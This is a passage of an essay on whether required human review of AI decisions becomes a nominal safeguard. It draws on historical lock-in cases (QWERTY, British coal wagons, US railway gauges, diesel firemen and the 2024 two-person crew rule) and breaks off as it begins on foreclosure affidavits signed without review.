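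In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) doubt that firms and public bodies can keep real review and still collect the savings they were promised. They write about British policing. An older, narrow tool gives an officer a risk score, and the officer adds knowledge of the circumstances that the tool lacks. A general-purpose model instead writes the whole analysis, such as a summary of the evidence in a case. To find what the summary has left out, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the original documents. *c* then approaches the cost of doing the job without the machine, so a real check would use up most of the savings.

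They also expect deployment to be hard to reverse because of sunk costs, staff who depend on the tool, and public promises about productivity. These pressures keep the tool in place but don't apply to the reviewer. But an organisation that can't give up the tool and can't afford to check it can choose only between a nominal reviewer and none.

The argument is conceptual, and its strength depends on the task. Checking sometimes takes much less work than doing. A programmer can run tests on code, and a lawyer can look up a citation faster than find one. An organisation might also accept part of the savings and spend the rest on careful review of a sample. Relins and Birks would reply that free-text analysis rarely has an agreed right answer, and that its error rate is unknown. These problems would also hamper the alternatives to checking everything. To plant an error in a summary, an auditor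 has to decide what a correct summary contains, and a manager can send the doubtful cases to a person only if the machine's confidence reliably indicates which cases are doubtful.

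## The QWERTY keyboard, railway gauges and Britain's coal wagons

Human sign-off on AI is too recent for anyone to know whether it will outlast its purpose. Economists have debated lock-in largely through three older examples: the typewriter keyboard layout, Britain's small coal wagons, and the width of railway track. The keyboard is the most famous, but there is little evidence that it does much harm today. There is far stronger evidence that the coal wagons were wasteful. In the American South, many railway companies abandoned an old track standard together.

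### How typists came to use QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal bar up against the paper, and neighbouring bars jammed if the typist struck their keys in quick succession. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged it to reduce the jams. By 1873, when the arms maker Remington took over production, he had nearly reached the layout now known as QWERTY.

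*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that Sholes designed his keyboard for speed, because speed sold typewriters, and rejects the popular story that he wanted to slow typists down. He made fast typing possible by placing type bars side by side only if their letters rarely occur together in English. Galbraith and Kay report that a typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, on Sholes's machine would strike two neighbouring bars in succession 146 times. With the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, the figure would be 2,358.

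But the jamming problem was temporary. By the 1890s several makers sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to write over 70 per cent of English words. Remington did not have a large lead either. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Schools and manuals first taught it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard, so QWERTY had an early lead in trained typists. Offices then had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave more people a reason to learn the layout. Employers seldom paid to teach a different one, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

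Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative and had beaten real competition. *Typing Errors*, their magazine version of the argument in Reason, describes a demonstration in Brooklyn in February 1889. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute there for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Remington's champion, Frank McGurrin, had won a New York contest the previous summer at 95.8 words a minute. Liebowitz and Margolis also note that most offices buying a typewriter then had no typists yet, so a maker with a better keyboard could have supplied trained typists with the machine.

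We lack evidence on whether makers did so in the years that mattered. Puffert observes that David showed independent schools teaching QWERTY, while Liebowitz and Margolis showed only that makers had an opportunity to teach something else. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, sided with David, even though he found that the layout was nearly the best available answer to a "serious but transient problem". By 2025 he and Galbraith doubted that QWERTY was a case of path dependence, partly because its inventors had designed it deliberately. But deliberate design doesn't rule out path dependence. Sholes could have found an excellent solution for the machines of 1873, and people could still have used it in 1923 mainly because they had learned it.

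### Whether switching would pay

David called QWERTY "the wrong system" because, he said, typists did much better with Dvorak's layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the Second World War in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis struggled to find the Navy's report and eventually got a copy from Dvorak International. They compare it with three later tests.

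| Test | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 learning Dvorak, 18 practising QWERTY | Speed rose 75 per cent on Dvorak, 28 per cent on QWERTY |
| US government, 1956 | 10 learning Dvorak, 10 of similar skill practising QWERTY | The Dvorak group took over 100 hours to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 learning Dvorak | 2.6 per cent faster than on QWERTY after 104 hours |
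| Oregon State University, 1978 | One group learning Dvorak | Up to 97.6 per cent of old speed after 100 hours |

The Navy's two groups were not comparable. Its report does not describe how the experimenters chose the typists, and it includes aptitude scores only for the Dvorak group. Those typists started at only 32 words a minute despite good dexterity, so practice on any keyboard would probably have helped them. The experimenters also measured the two groups' progress differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted early progress as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. Dvorak also owned the patent on his keyboard, served as a Navy efficiency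 expert during the war and, by one later account, ran the experiment himself.

That account came from Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who ran the 1956 test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. After the Dvorak group had regained its old speed, both groups trained further, which made Strong's design closer to the choice an employer faces. The Dvorak typists also made more errors, according to the passages that Galbraith and Kay quote. Strong advised against a change, and the government decided to keep QWERTY within months of announcing the test, according to the Library of Congress's *There'll always be a Q-W-E-R-T-Y*. The federal government employed enough typists to change layouts without waiting for other employers, so its refusal is hard to blame on a lack of coordination.

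However, Strong tested people who already typed on QWERTY, whereas a beginner has nothing to unlearn. Studies of hand and finger movement bear more directly on which layout is better in itself. According to Kay, three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found advantages for Dvorak of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, puts the advantage of Dvorak and other alternatives at about 10 per cent, according to Puffert.

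With these figures, retraining is a closer call than either side suggests. Suppose that a typist loses 100 hours of work to retraining and then types 5 per cent faster. Someone who types for 1,000 hours a year would need two years to recover the lost output. With a 10 per cent gain it would take one year, and with a 2.3 per cent gain more than four. A person with decades of typing ahead might find that worthwhile, but an employer whose typists often leave might not. In Strong's experiment with twenty people, however, the same hours of practice on QWERTY brought more improvement than retraining. That is the strongest evidence against retraining, and it applies even to typists with decades of work ahead.

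Kay objects that in a competitive market, an advantage of even 2 to 6 per cent should normally be enough to win, so if Dvorak has one, something must be blocking it. For much of the twentieth century, the obstacle could have been that Dvorak machines were hard to find at work. Now almost any computer can change layouts, but few people switch. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as further evidence that Dvorak offers too little benefit. Another possible explanation is that most people learn QWERTY first and never consider anything else. Either way, a person can now switch without persuading an employer or a manufacturer, so little of the lock-in between people remains.

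David's claim that QWERTY became the standard because of its history is still plausible, but there is no good evidence for the stronger claim that people would gain by changing it. In the terms Liebowitz and Margolis introduced later, QWERTY may show first- or second-degree path dependence, but nobody has shown that it is a remediable error.

Hossain and Morgan (2009) tried to test the theory directly in *The Quest for QWERTY* by having people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of them worse by design. In some sessions the worse platform had no competitor for the first third of the market's life. Participants never got stuck on it in 60 rounds of competition. The economist Tyler Cowen, in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), took the result as grounds for abandoning David's theory.

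Bozzo (2009) replied on another blog that the experiment did not contain increasing returns of the kind David described, so nobody should have expected the participants to get stuck. In a later experiment, Heggedal and Helland (2012) first reproduced the result, then raised some of the payoffs for players who failed to settle on the same platform. The change did not affect which platform was better or which was the safer choice, but participants moved to the better one less reliably. People can evidently escape a bad standard in some conditions, but small details of the incentives affect whether they do. Switching platforms in a laboratory also doesn't require months of retraining.

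### Coal wagons and the rights of their owners

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried Britain's coal. A typical wagon held about 10 tons. In 1944 private owners had about 600,000 wagons and the railway companies about 660,000, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1944). The private owners included collieries and coal dealers, as well as breweries and oil companies, according to HMRS, a society that keeps historical railway records for modellers.

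Colliery ownership of coal wagons suited both the collieries and the railways in the mid-nineteenth century. Regulators gave wagon owners legal rights to protect them from unfair treatment by the railways. A railway had to carry an owner's wagon at a set rate, however outdated the wagon was, or pay the owner substantial compensation. By the early twentieth century, these rights had made modernisation expensive. Scott (2001) argues in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* that the scattered ownership of wagons and the equipment built around them blocked gradual change, while the need to compensate owners made a complete change unprofitable.

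Puffert reports Scott's estimates that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut their operating costs by about 56 per cent, and that the investment would have earned a social return of about 24 per cent a year, counting the gains to everyone and not only to the railways. The railways' own return was too low to justify the expense, partly because they would have had to pay the owners and partly because they would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

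The wagons' bearings help explain why the savings would have come so late. In a 2003 book excerpted in Steamindex's *Background factors*, E. A. Gibbins, a fierce critic of government railway policy, describes a study the railway companies made in 1944. About 76 per cent of private wagons had grease-lubricated bearings, which overheated ten times as often as oil-lubricated ones. Trains with grease-lubricated wagons could run only half as far as fast freight trains before stopping for a safety check, and were so slow that two of them took up as much room in the timetable as three trains with oil-lubricated wagons.

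A single old wagon could therefore slow down a train of modern ones. Suppose each train has 50 wagons, picked at random from the whole stock. If 95 per cent of the wagons are modern, only about one train in 13 contains no old ones. If 99 per cent are modern, six trains in ten contain none. Almost all the gain in speed comes with the last few replacements, so the companies that pay for the first ones get very little for their money. A railway could run some trains with only modern wagons, but sorting them would take time and siding space.

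Van Vleck (1997), in *Delivering coal by road and rail in Britain*, defended the small wagons, arguing that critics had looked only at the railways' costs. A small wagon could deliver a small load close to the customer, which saved expensive carting by road. Larger wagons might have made the railway journey cheaper but the last few miles more expensive. If so, the small wagons Veblen criticised were a sensible part of a system that included road delivery.

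Scott (1999), in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons*, challenged this defence. According to Puffert's summary of the evidence, few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Van Vleck had also assumed, when estimating the savings from replacing the wagons, that their ownership and the regulations would stay the same. Scott included changes to both, which explains most of the difference between their estimates. Van Vleck's lower figure may therefore be a fair guide to what a railway could have saved by acting alone under the existing rules, but Scott's is a better guide to what Britain lost by keeping those rules.

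The Ministry of Transport Act 1919 gave the government the power to buy the private wagons, but it did not use that power over the next twenty years, and in October 1941 a minister said it still had no intention of doing so (Hansard, 1941). When the Second World War began, the government instead requisitioned nearly all the private wagons, about 578,000 by 1941, and the railways ran them as a common pool.

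After the war, the transport minister, Alfred Barnes, told Parliament that pooling had brought "substantial operating economies" (Hansard, 1946). A speaker in a debate the next year said it had reduced the hauling of empty wagons (Hansard, 1947). A private wagon normally had to go back to its owner, whereas a railway could send a pooled one to the nearest load. The railways made these savings with the same small, old wagons, so at least part of the problem was who controlled them.

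The owners kept their claim to compensation until nationalisation. On 1 January 1948 the new British Transport Commission, a public body, paid £43 million for 544,000 private wagons, or about £79 each. Gibbins complains that the price ignored the wagons' poor condition and that the Commission had to scrap 55,000 of them in the first year. Puffert writes that a remedy "followed quickly" once the ownership rules had changed, but by Gibbins's figures 27 per cent of the wagons were still in use ten years later, partly because British Railways could not get enough steel to replace them.

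Of the three cases, the coal wagons come closest to the remediable inefficiency that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone could find. Puffert thinks the case probably qualifies but notes that Scott estimated what better wagons would have saved, not what it would have cost to change the law and overcome the owners' resistance. With the wartime pool, the government ordered a change in who controlled the wagons as soon as it had a strong enough reason. In peacetime it would have had to bargain with the owners, which might have used up some of the gain.

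### How North America got a common track gauge

Railways, like keyboards, inherited a standard from equipment that soon disappeared. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, now used on more than half of the world's railways, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for railways elsewhere. A rival team of engineers had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to Puffert, many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge but do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

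A much greater cost arises where tracks of different widths meet. Passengers have to change trains, and workers have to transfer freight or fit wagons with different wheels. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) uses simulations to study how these breaks in gauge arise. A new line usually adopts the gauge of the lines it connects to, so an engineer's early choice can spread across a region. A break forms when the region's network expands and meets one with a different gauge.

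Early builders seldom foresaw this, because most wanted to serve local traffic. Some also had good technical reasons to choose a different gauge from Stephenson's. In the late 1830s, locomotive builders found it hard to fit more powerful engines between his rails, so engineers in several regions chose wider tracks. Better locomotive designs soon removed most of this advantage. From the 1860s, other engineers chose narrower tracks, which could follow tighter curves through mountains and needed fewer bridges and tunnels. By the 1870s, North America had six gauges in widespread use.

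Most railways in the southern United States used a gauge of 5 feet, while the lines to the north used the standard gauge or one very close to it. A southern railway with three southern neighbours and one northern neighbour would be worse off converting alone, because it would lose three through connections and gain one. If its southern neighbours converted at the same time, it would keep those three connections and gain the fourth. Two large railways with important traffic to the north, the Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio, converted their 5-foot lines in 1881 and 1885, and each conversion left the remaining 5-foot railways more isolated.

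In February 1886 the remaining companies met in Atlanta and agreed to convert together to a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for the same trains to run on both. Many of them already had a way to make and enforce joint decisions through the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel formed to control freight rates. On 31 May and 1 June, crews moved one rail 3 inches inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track. The work went so quickly because the companies had spent months preparing, driving spikes for the new position and altering locomotives and wagons. Narrowing the track was also far cheaper than widening it would have been, because the sleepers, bridges and tunnels were already large enough.

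This case supports the critics of path dependence. The companies saw that they would gain from a common gauge and coordinated to adopt one without a government order. Puffert agrees that forward-looking companies removed much of the worst diversity of gauges through agreements of this kind and by merging into larger systems. But they did not use the opportunity to choose the best gauge. He notes that wherever railways have settled on a common gauge, it has been one of the earliest.

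Other countries had more to convert by the time the benefits became clear. Spain's wider gauge mattered little while most of its traffic was domestic, but became more of a burden as its economy integrated with the rest of the European Union. By then conversion was estimated to cost about $5 billion, which Puffert wrote had so far ruled it out. Australia had three regional gauges and India made extensive use of two, each with a large network of track and trains. Both countries took about a century to make substantial progress. A country with several large networks has to decide which of them will bear the cost of converting. The American South had a single gauge, and converted in 1886 with one cheap adjustment.

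### Which of these conditions could apply to human reviewers

Anyone who proposes to replace human sign-off with audits should first have better evidence than the Navy had for Dvorak. A company that sells auditing software has a stake in the result, as Dvorak did with his keyboard. A fair test would also give both sides the same resources, as Strong did. If a hospital spends $100,000 on an audit system, the right comparison is with the same reviewers after $100,000 of extra time and training. Almost any alternative would look better than reviewers who have ten seconds per case.

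Even if the alternative proves better, some people may have a right to the old arrangement, as the wagon owners did. Professionals whose signature the law requires can fairly argue that they trained for years because of that law. Unions that won places for their members on train crews had a comparable claim. A government may find it cheaper to pay such people than to fight them. But the wagon owners' rights protected them from a real danger when the law created those rights, and a signature requirement could likewise be sensible at first and become expensive to remove decades later.

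The benefits of audits could also arrive late. An insurer can't tell whether one hospital's error rate is good until most hospitals report theirs in the same way. It can then charge the careful ones less. The first hospitals to report would pay for the system and get no discount, just as a railway gained little speed from its first modern wagons. This is an argument by analogy, and it would fail if a large insurer already had enough data from its own customers to set prices.

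A government, a dominant insurer or an industry association could move many firms at once. The right one depends on who gains from the change. The southern railways needed only to agree among themselves, because each company benefited when they all converted. Britain's private wagon owners would have lost valuable rights, so little changed until the state took control. An agreement among firms about nominal review would leave out the patients and claimants whom errors harm, and the firms may well agree to drop the signature without replacing it.

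## Firemen on diesel locomotives and the two-person train crew

A steam locomotive needed an engineer to drive it and a fireman to keep up the fire that made the steam. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but for decades most of those in the United States carried a fireman anyway. The railroads complained that they were paying for a job that no longer existed, and the firemen's union answered that the fireman was the engineer's second pair of eyes. The dispute was over whether the fireman had become a nominal safeguard or was an effective one that the railroads wanted to remove to save his wages. It lasted some fifty years, and American railroads and unions are now having a similar argument about the second person on a freight train.

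### A cheap promise in 1937

Firemen did not automatically move from steam to diesel. Some railroads ran electric locomotives without them as early as 1910, and in the 1920s some used diesels without them to sort freight cars in yards, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), one of several panels American presidents appointed to investigate the dispute. When diesels began to pull fast passenger trains in the early 1930s, several railroads put firemen on them as a matter of routine, and others did so only after long negotiations and a strike threat.

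The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen began signing agreements with individual railroads in 1933, according to the appeals court judge Leventhal (1967) in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company*. In February 1937, the union and most of the industry signed the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on nearly every diesel. The main exceptions were locomotives with less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels and some electric commuter trains.

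This promise required little of the railroads at the time. The largest companies had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, so the agreement affected about one locomotive in 200. Nine railroads negotiated it. Six owned no diesels, and the other three ran electric commuter trains that they wanted to operate without firemen, which the agreement allowed. The railroads supplied these details in 1985, when they had an interest in showing that their predecessors had signed without much thought.

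The cost grew each time a diesel replaced a steam locomotive. The railroads finished switching to diesels around 1959, and by 1963 the dispute involved about 30,000 firemen's jobs. If the union had waited until 1959 to ask for firemen on every diesel, the railroads would have had far more reason to refuse. In that sense the arrangement was path dependent, whether or not the firemen were useful.

Federal and state law both made the promise hard to withdraw. The Railway Labor Act, which governs labour relations on American railroads, keeps existing work rules in force until the two sides have completed a long series of notices, negotiations and mediation. Some states also had full-crew laws, which set minimum crews for trains, so a railroad there had to fill certain jobs whatever it agreed with the union.

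For years the union kept trying to add firemen. In May 1950 it struck for six days to get a second fireman on some diesels, and the agreement that followed changed the 1937 terms only slightly. The railroads made their first concerted attempt to end the fireman requirement in 1956, but they dropped the effort and agreed to leave the matter for three years.

### What a fireman did without a fire

The two sides disagreed less about the fireman's work than their slogans suggested. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963) found that the railroads accepted most of that work as necessary. Someone had to watch the left side of the track, pass signals to the engineer, and find and correct faults in the locomotive. But the railroads argued that the brakeman, who usually also rode in a freight locomotive, could do these things. They accepted firemen on passenger trains, where only two people rode in the cab.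 The union implied that some firemen's jobs in yards and on branch lines could be eliminated, at least in daylight.

The main question on freight trains was how much a third person added. Suppose an engineer misses one signal in 10,000, and a lookout notices nine out of ten of those misses. Over a million signals, the engineer would miss 100, and the brakeman would catch 90 of them. An equally alert fireman would catch only nine more. If both tended to be distracted at the same moments, or each relied on the other to look, the fireman would add even less. On a passenger train, with no brakeman in the cab, the same fireman would catch all 90.

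A fireman could therefore do his job well and still make little difference. His oversight was real, because he was checking and could warn the engineer. But it can look the same as nominal oversight in the accident statistics, and the employer pays the same wage for either.

In 1963 an arbitration board, Board 282, found no evidence for the charge that firemen did nothing useful and called the charge irresponsible, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), which quotes its findings. Board 282 still concluded that freight trains did not need a fireman, because a brakeman was usually in the cab.

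The union had better arguments than the slogan about idle firemen suggested. In 1970 it presented statistical evidence that accident rates had risen as the number of firemen fell, and medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without one. The railroads replied that the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. Emergency Board No. 177 did not find the union's evidence strong enough to overturn the earlier findings.

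The union also pointed out that engineers started as firemen, and that cutting firemen's jobs had contributed to a shortage of engineers. This was a reason to have a second person in the cab even if he never caught a mistake. But a railroad could meet that need with a training programme instead of a fireman on every train.

### How the railroads removed most firemen

On 2 November 1959 the railroads formally proposed to decide for themselves when a diesel needed a fireman. The union responded by proposing to use firemen more widely. Both sides agreed to let a presidential commission study this and other disputed work rules. The commission had five members each from the railroads, the unions and the public. It held 96 days of hearings, and its public members also rode trains to observe the work.

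In February 1962 the commission recommended that railroads hire no more firemen for freight trains and yards. Firemen with at least ten years' service would keep their jobs, and the others would leave with compensation. The commission gave particular weight to a Canadian inquiry that had also found firemen unnecessary on freight and yard diesels. After that inquiry, the Canadian union had agreed to let trains run without them. U.S. railroads accepted the commission's report, but the unions rejected it.

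The next year, the country came close to a national rail strike. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the parties had exhausted the ordinary procedures, so the railroads could change the rules and the unions could strike. President Kennedy appointed Emergency Board No. 154, which delayed a strike but could not impose a settlement. In July the unions rejected a ruling by the Secretary of Labor and then one by Arthur Goldberg, a Supreme Court justice. A strike would have stopped traffic on 92 per cent of the country's railroad mileage.

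On 28 August 1963 Congress for the first time required arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. It limited the arbitrators' ruling to two years. The law created Board 282, with two members from the railroads, two from the unions and three from the public.

The board's award, issued on 26 November, allowed railroads to eliminate up to 90 per cent of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards. The union could choose which 10 per cent to keep in each district. A fireman's treatment under the award depended mainly on how long he had worked.

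| Fireman's service | What the award provided |
|---|---|
| Two years or less | Left at once with severance pay, in some cases as much as six months' wages |
| Over two years, but no work in the past two | Left without severance pay |
| Over two years, but only part-time work | Could take severance pay, or keep a claim to the jobs railroads still had to fill |
| Two to ten years of regular work | Stayed until the railroad offered a comparable job, with earnings guaranteed for five years after the move |
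| Over ten years of regular work | Kept a job until retirement or resignation |

By the time the award expired, the railroads had eliminated about 18,000 of the jobs it covered, or 60 per cent. The protection for long-serving firemen probably explains much of the gap between 60 and 90 per cent. Leventhal puts the separation payments at about $36 million and reports that 1,200 firemen moved to comparable jobs. By 1970 the industry had saved more than $1 billion, according to Emergency Board No. 177.

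With savings this large, Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why the railroads had not bought the firemen out years earlier. One reason may be that compensation went to individual firemen and did nothing for their union. If every fireman could stay until he retired, none would lose wages, but their union would still lose its members as they retired.

### What happened when the award expired

The award expired for the firemen on 30 March 1966, after a short extension. Both sides had spent much of the two years planning for this date instead of negotiating. The union believed the old agreement would revive and the jobs would return, while the railroads believed the cuts were permanent. The union struck 12 railroads when they did not restore the jobs, and a court stopped the strike within days.

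Leventhal, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the cuts remained in force. Under the Railway Labor Act, work rules stay in force until someone changes them through the required procedures. The award had created a "new plateau", so the union would have to negotiate to reverse the cuts. He also ruled that the railroads had broken their duty to bargain with the firemen over what would follow the award.

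The rule that had protected firemen on diesels before 1963 thus made it hard to bring them back after 1966. A legal default of this kind preserves whatever staffing is already in place, so one short intervention by Congress had a lasting effect.

The cuts had some independent support. When a joint board that studied their consequences reported in January 1966, the engineers' union representative sided with the two railroad representatives, and only the firemen's representative disagreed. The support of the engineers' representative carries some weight, since firemen assisted engineers.

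The firemen's union kept trying to recover the 18,000 jobs. In July 1970 it struck three railroads, the industry threatened to shut down the rest, and President Nixon appointed Emergency Board No. 177. The railroads estimated that restoring the jobs would add $233 million a year to the $179 million they already spent on firemen, bringing the total to about two-thirds of their 1969 net operating income. The board rejected the demand but also concluded that imposed settlements had failed, because the 1963 award had become "a battleground for litigation".

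In its own plan, the board recommended creating a job that combined the work of firemen and brakemen, hiring no more firemen, and letting current firemen keep their jobs until they left. The plan relied on a merger in January 1969, when the firemen's brotherhood joined three others, including one for brakemen, to form the United Transportation Union. A single union could accept the combined job, whereas two separate unions would have competed for it. The board also asked the union not to oppose repeal of the state full-crew laws, since a national agreement could not override those laws.

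The fireman's job survived partly as an apprenticeship. A training agreement described by the United Transportation Union required each railroad to train firemen for promotion to engineer, and its terms covered people hired after 19 July 1972. About 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. Some states still required firemen on passenger trains.

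In June 1985 the railroads and the union reached a national agreement that would have sent the firemen's issue to arbitration if talks failed. Every other group in the union accepted it, but the union's rules let each occupation veto a national agreement. Firemen held roughly 7 per cent of the jobs the union represented, and their committees rejected the agreement by 46 votes to 43, which held it up for everyone.

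President Reagan then appointed Emergency Board No. 208. In September 1985 it called the job unnecessary and recommended ending it by attrition, that is, by not replacing firemen who left. The 1962 commission had already proposed attrition for firemen with ten years' service. The longest-serving of them could have reached retirement while the dispute continued.

### From five people to one

Other jobs on the train were disappearing too. Average crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Union Agrees to Smaller Crews* (1991) describes an agreement that let the Burlington Northern railroad run some trains with a conductor and no brakeman. Most freight trains now carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages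 the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

The case for keeping conductors is stronger than the case for firemen in one respect, because conductors do physical work away from the cab, such as setting hand brakes or separating cars to clear a blocked road crossing. An engineer working alone has to leave the controls to do it. Railroads have looked for other ways to do this work. Union Pacific considered testing a conductor who would drive to stopped trains in a truck, according to Railway Age's *UP, SMART-TD Ratify Agreement*. The railroad agreed to close its proposal to redeploy conductors if their union, SMART-TD, ratified a new agreement, which it did.

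One-person crews became a political issue after a crude oil train with a single crew member derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave the area. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the size of the crew had contributed. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, later attributed the accident to the crew member's failure to follow rules. Crew size could still have mattered, because a second crew member might have noticed the failure.

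In 2016 the FRA proposed requiring two people on most trains, but admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal for lack of evidence and tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes. Another federal appeals court struck down that decision in 2021. The FRA proposed a two-person requirement again in 2022 and adopted a final rule in April 2024.

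The rule requires two people by default, but railroads can use one by notifying the FRA or getting its approval. Small and medium-sized railroads can give notice if they had already run one-person trains for two years, or if the one-person trains carry no hazardous materials. They must also fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and eventually stops the train if the engineer does not respond. The largest railroads need approval, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. Applicants must submit a risk assessment and convince the FRA that one person would be at least as safe as two.

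### The 2026 ruling

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one. The judges asked whether the FRA had acted within its powers and explained itself reasonably, not whether two people are safer than one. That test gives an agency a lot of discretion.

The majority held that the FRA's power to issue safety rules "as necessary" lets it decide when to act without first proving that a rule is essential. It said the FRA did not need statistics either, and quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." Judge Branch, who dissented, thought the FRA had offered speculation.

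| Evidence before the court | How the FRA and the majority used it | Judge Branch's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long | Longer trains are harder to operate safely | The underlying study covered 2008 to 2017, so it showed no change since 2019 |
| The rate of accidents caused by human error rose by over 40 per cent from 2013 to 2022 | Railroads should be careful about removing people | Nothing linked the accidents to crew size |
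| Six research reports on how crews work | A second person can notice and correct errors | The FRA had found the same reports insufficient in 2019 |
| Automatic braking systems are new and sometimes fail | They do not perform eight of the conductor's safety tasks | The FRA's support for this concern went back to a 2009 report it had already considered |
| About 13,500 public comments, and testimony at a hearing | Crews described close calls and lives saved | The FRA identified no accident caused by having only one person |

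Another weakness of the accident figures is that the rise in human error happened mostly with two-person crews, since all main-line trains of the largest railroads, and most other trains, already carried at least two people. The rise may be a reason for caution, but it can't show that a second person prevents errors.

The testimony is more informative about what conductors do. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and waved the child away, which an automatic brake or an alerter would not have done. But such stories can't show how often these events happen, or how often a second person distracts the engineer.

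The railroads had no good evidence on the other side, and the majority noted that they had not shown that crew size makes no difference to safety. Accident records may never settle the matter, because catastrophic accidents are so rare. Suppose two-person trains have one every 100 million train-miles, and one-person trains have them twice as often. If one-person trains ran 10 million miles a year, they would average two such accidents in a decade, but would have about a one-in-seven chance of having none. Two-person trains covering the same distance would have two or more about a quarter of the time. Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting hazards in a simulator, as an auditor plants errors for a reviewer, and comparing how many a lone engineer and a crew of two miss.

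The judges also disagreed about whether the FRA had to explain its change of position. The majority held that the 2019 decision had no force after a court struck it down, so there was no policy to reverse, and that the FRA had given good reasons anyway. Judge Branch replied that the FRA had admitted changing its position, and that the earlier court had objected to the attempt to block state laws but had not disputed the finding that evidence for a two-person rule was lacking. Her reading seems closer to what happened, although an agency may reasonably weigh the same uncertain evidence differently the second time.

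Her argument about cost is harder to answer. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, counting equipment, paperwork and risk assessments but not wages for second crew members. It reasoned that railroads with two-person crews would keep them, and that those wanting to use one person could apply. The majority added that when the FRA did count wages, in 2016, they came to only about $2 million over ten years after exemptions.

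But requiring a second person can improve safety only on trains that would otherwise run with one person, and on those trains the railroad has to pay the extra wages. The second person's presence can be a large benefit overall only if the rule keeps many conductors on trains, and then their wages are a large cost. The FRA could have estimated the benefit and the wages for the same number of trains. The other parts of the rule, such as alerters, may still be worth having on their own.

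When the evidence is this thin, the result depends largely on who has the burden of proof. In 1963 Emergency Board No. 154 proposed that a railroad could leave a fireman's job vacant unless the union showed that this would endanger safety or overburden the rest of the crew. The 2024 rule requires the largest railroads to show that removing a conductor would do no harm. Lawmakers could include a similar exemption in a law that requires a person to approve an AI system's decisions, and they would also have to decide who must prove whether removing that person is safe.

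Such an exit matters only if railroads can meet the standard for using it. The railroads called that standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and the majority dismissed this as speculation. At the hearing, the FRA said it expected two people to remain the general rule. A railroad that wins approval must send the FRA yearly safety data from its one-person trains. That data would begin to fill the gap in the evidence, but for the largest railroads, the FRA would have to approve a first application before any such data existed.

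## Mortgage affidavits and insurance denials signed without review

In two American cases, the law required a person's judgement, but companies supplied little more than a signature. Mortgage companies had employees swear to facts about loans without reading the files, and the health insurer Cigna had doctors sign claim denials in batches. The mortgage practice became a national scandal within a year after defence lawyers questioned one signer under oath. Cigna's system ran for more than a decade before reporters described it, and no court has yet decided whether it was lawful.

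### What a foreclosure affidavit was for

In about half of US states, a lender has to sue before it can take the home of someone who has stopped paying. Most owners never respond to the suit, and the lender asks the judge to decide without a trial. Instead of calling a witness, it files an affidavit, a sworn statement that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain sum. Court rules require the signer to have personal knowledge of these facts, which for a bank employee means having looked at the bank's loan records. The oath protects the borrower because a lawyer can question the signer, and a prosecutor can charge a signer who lies.

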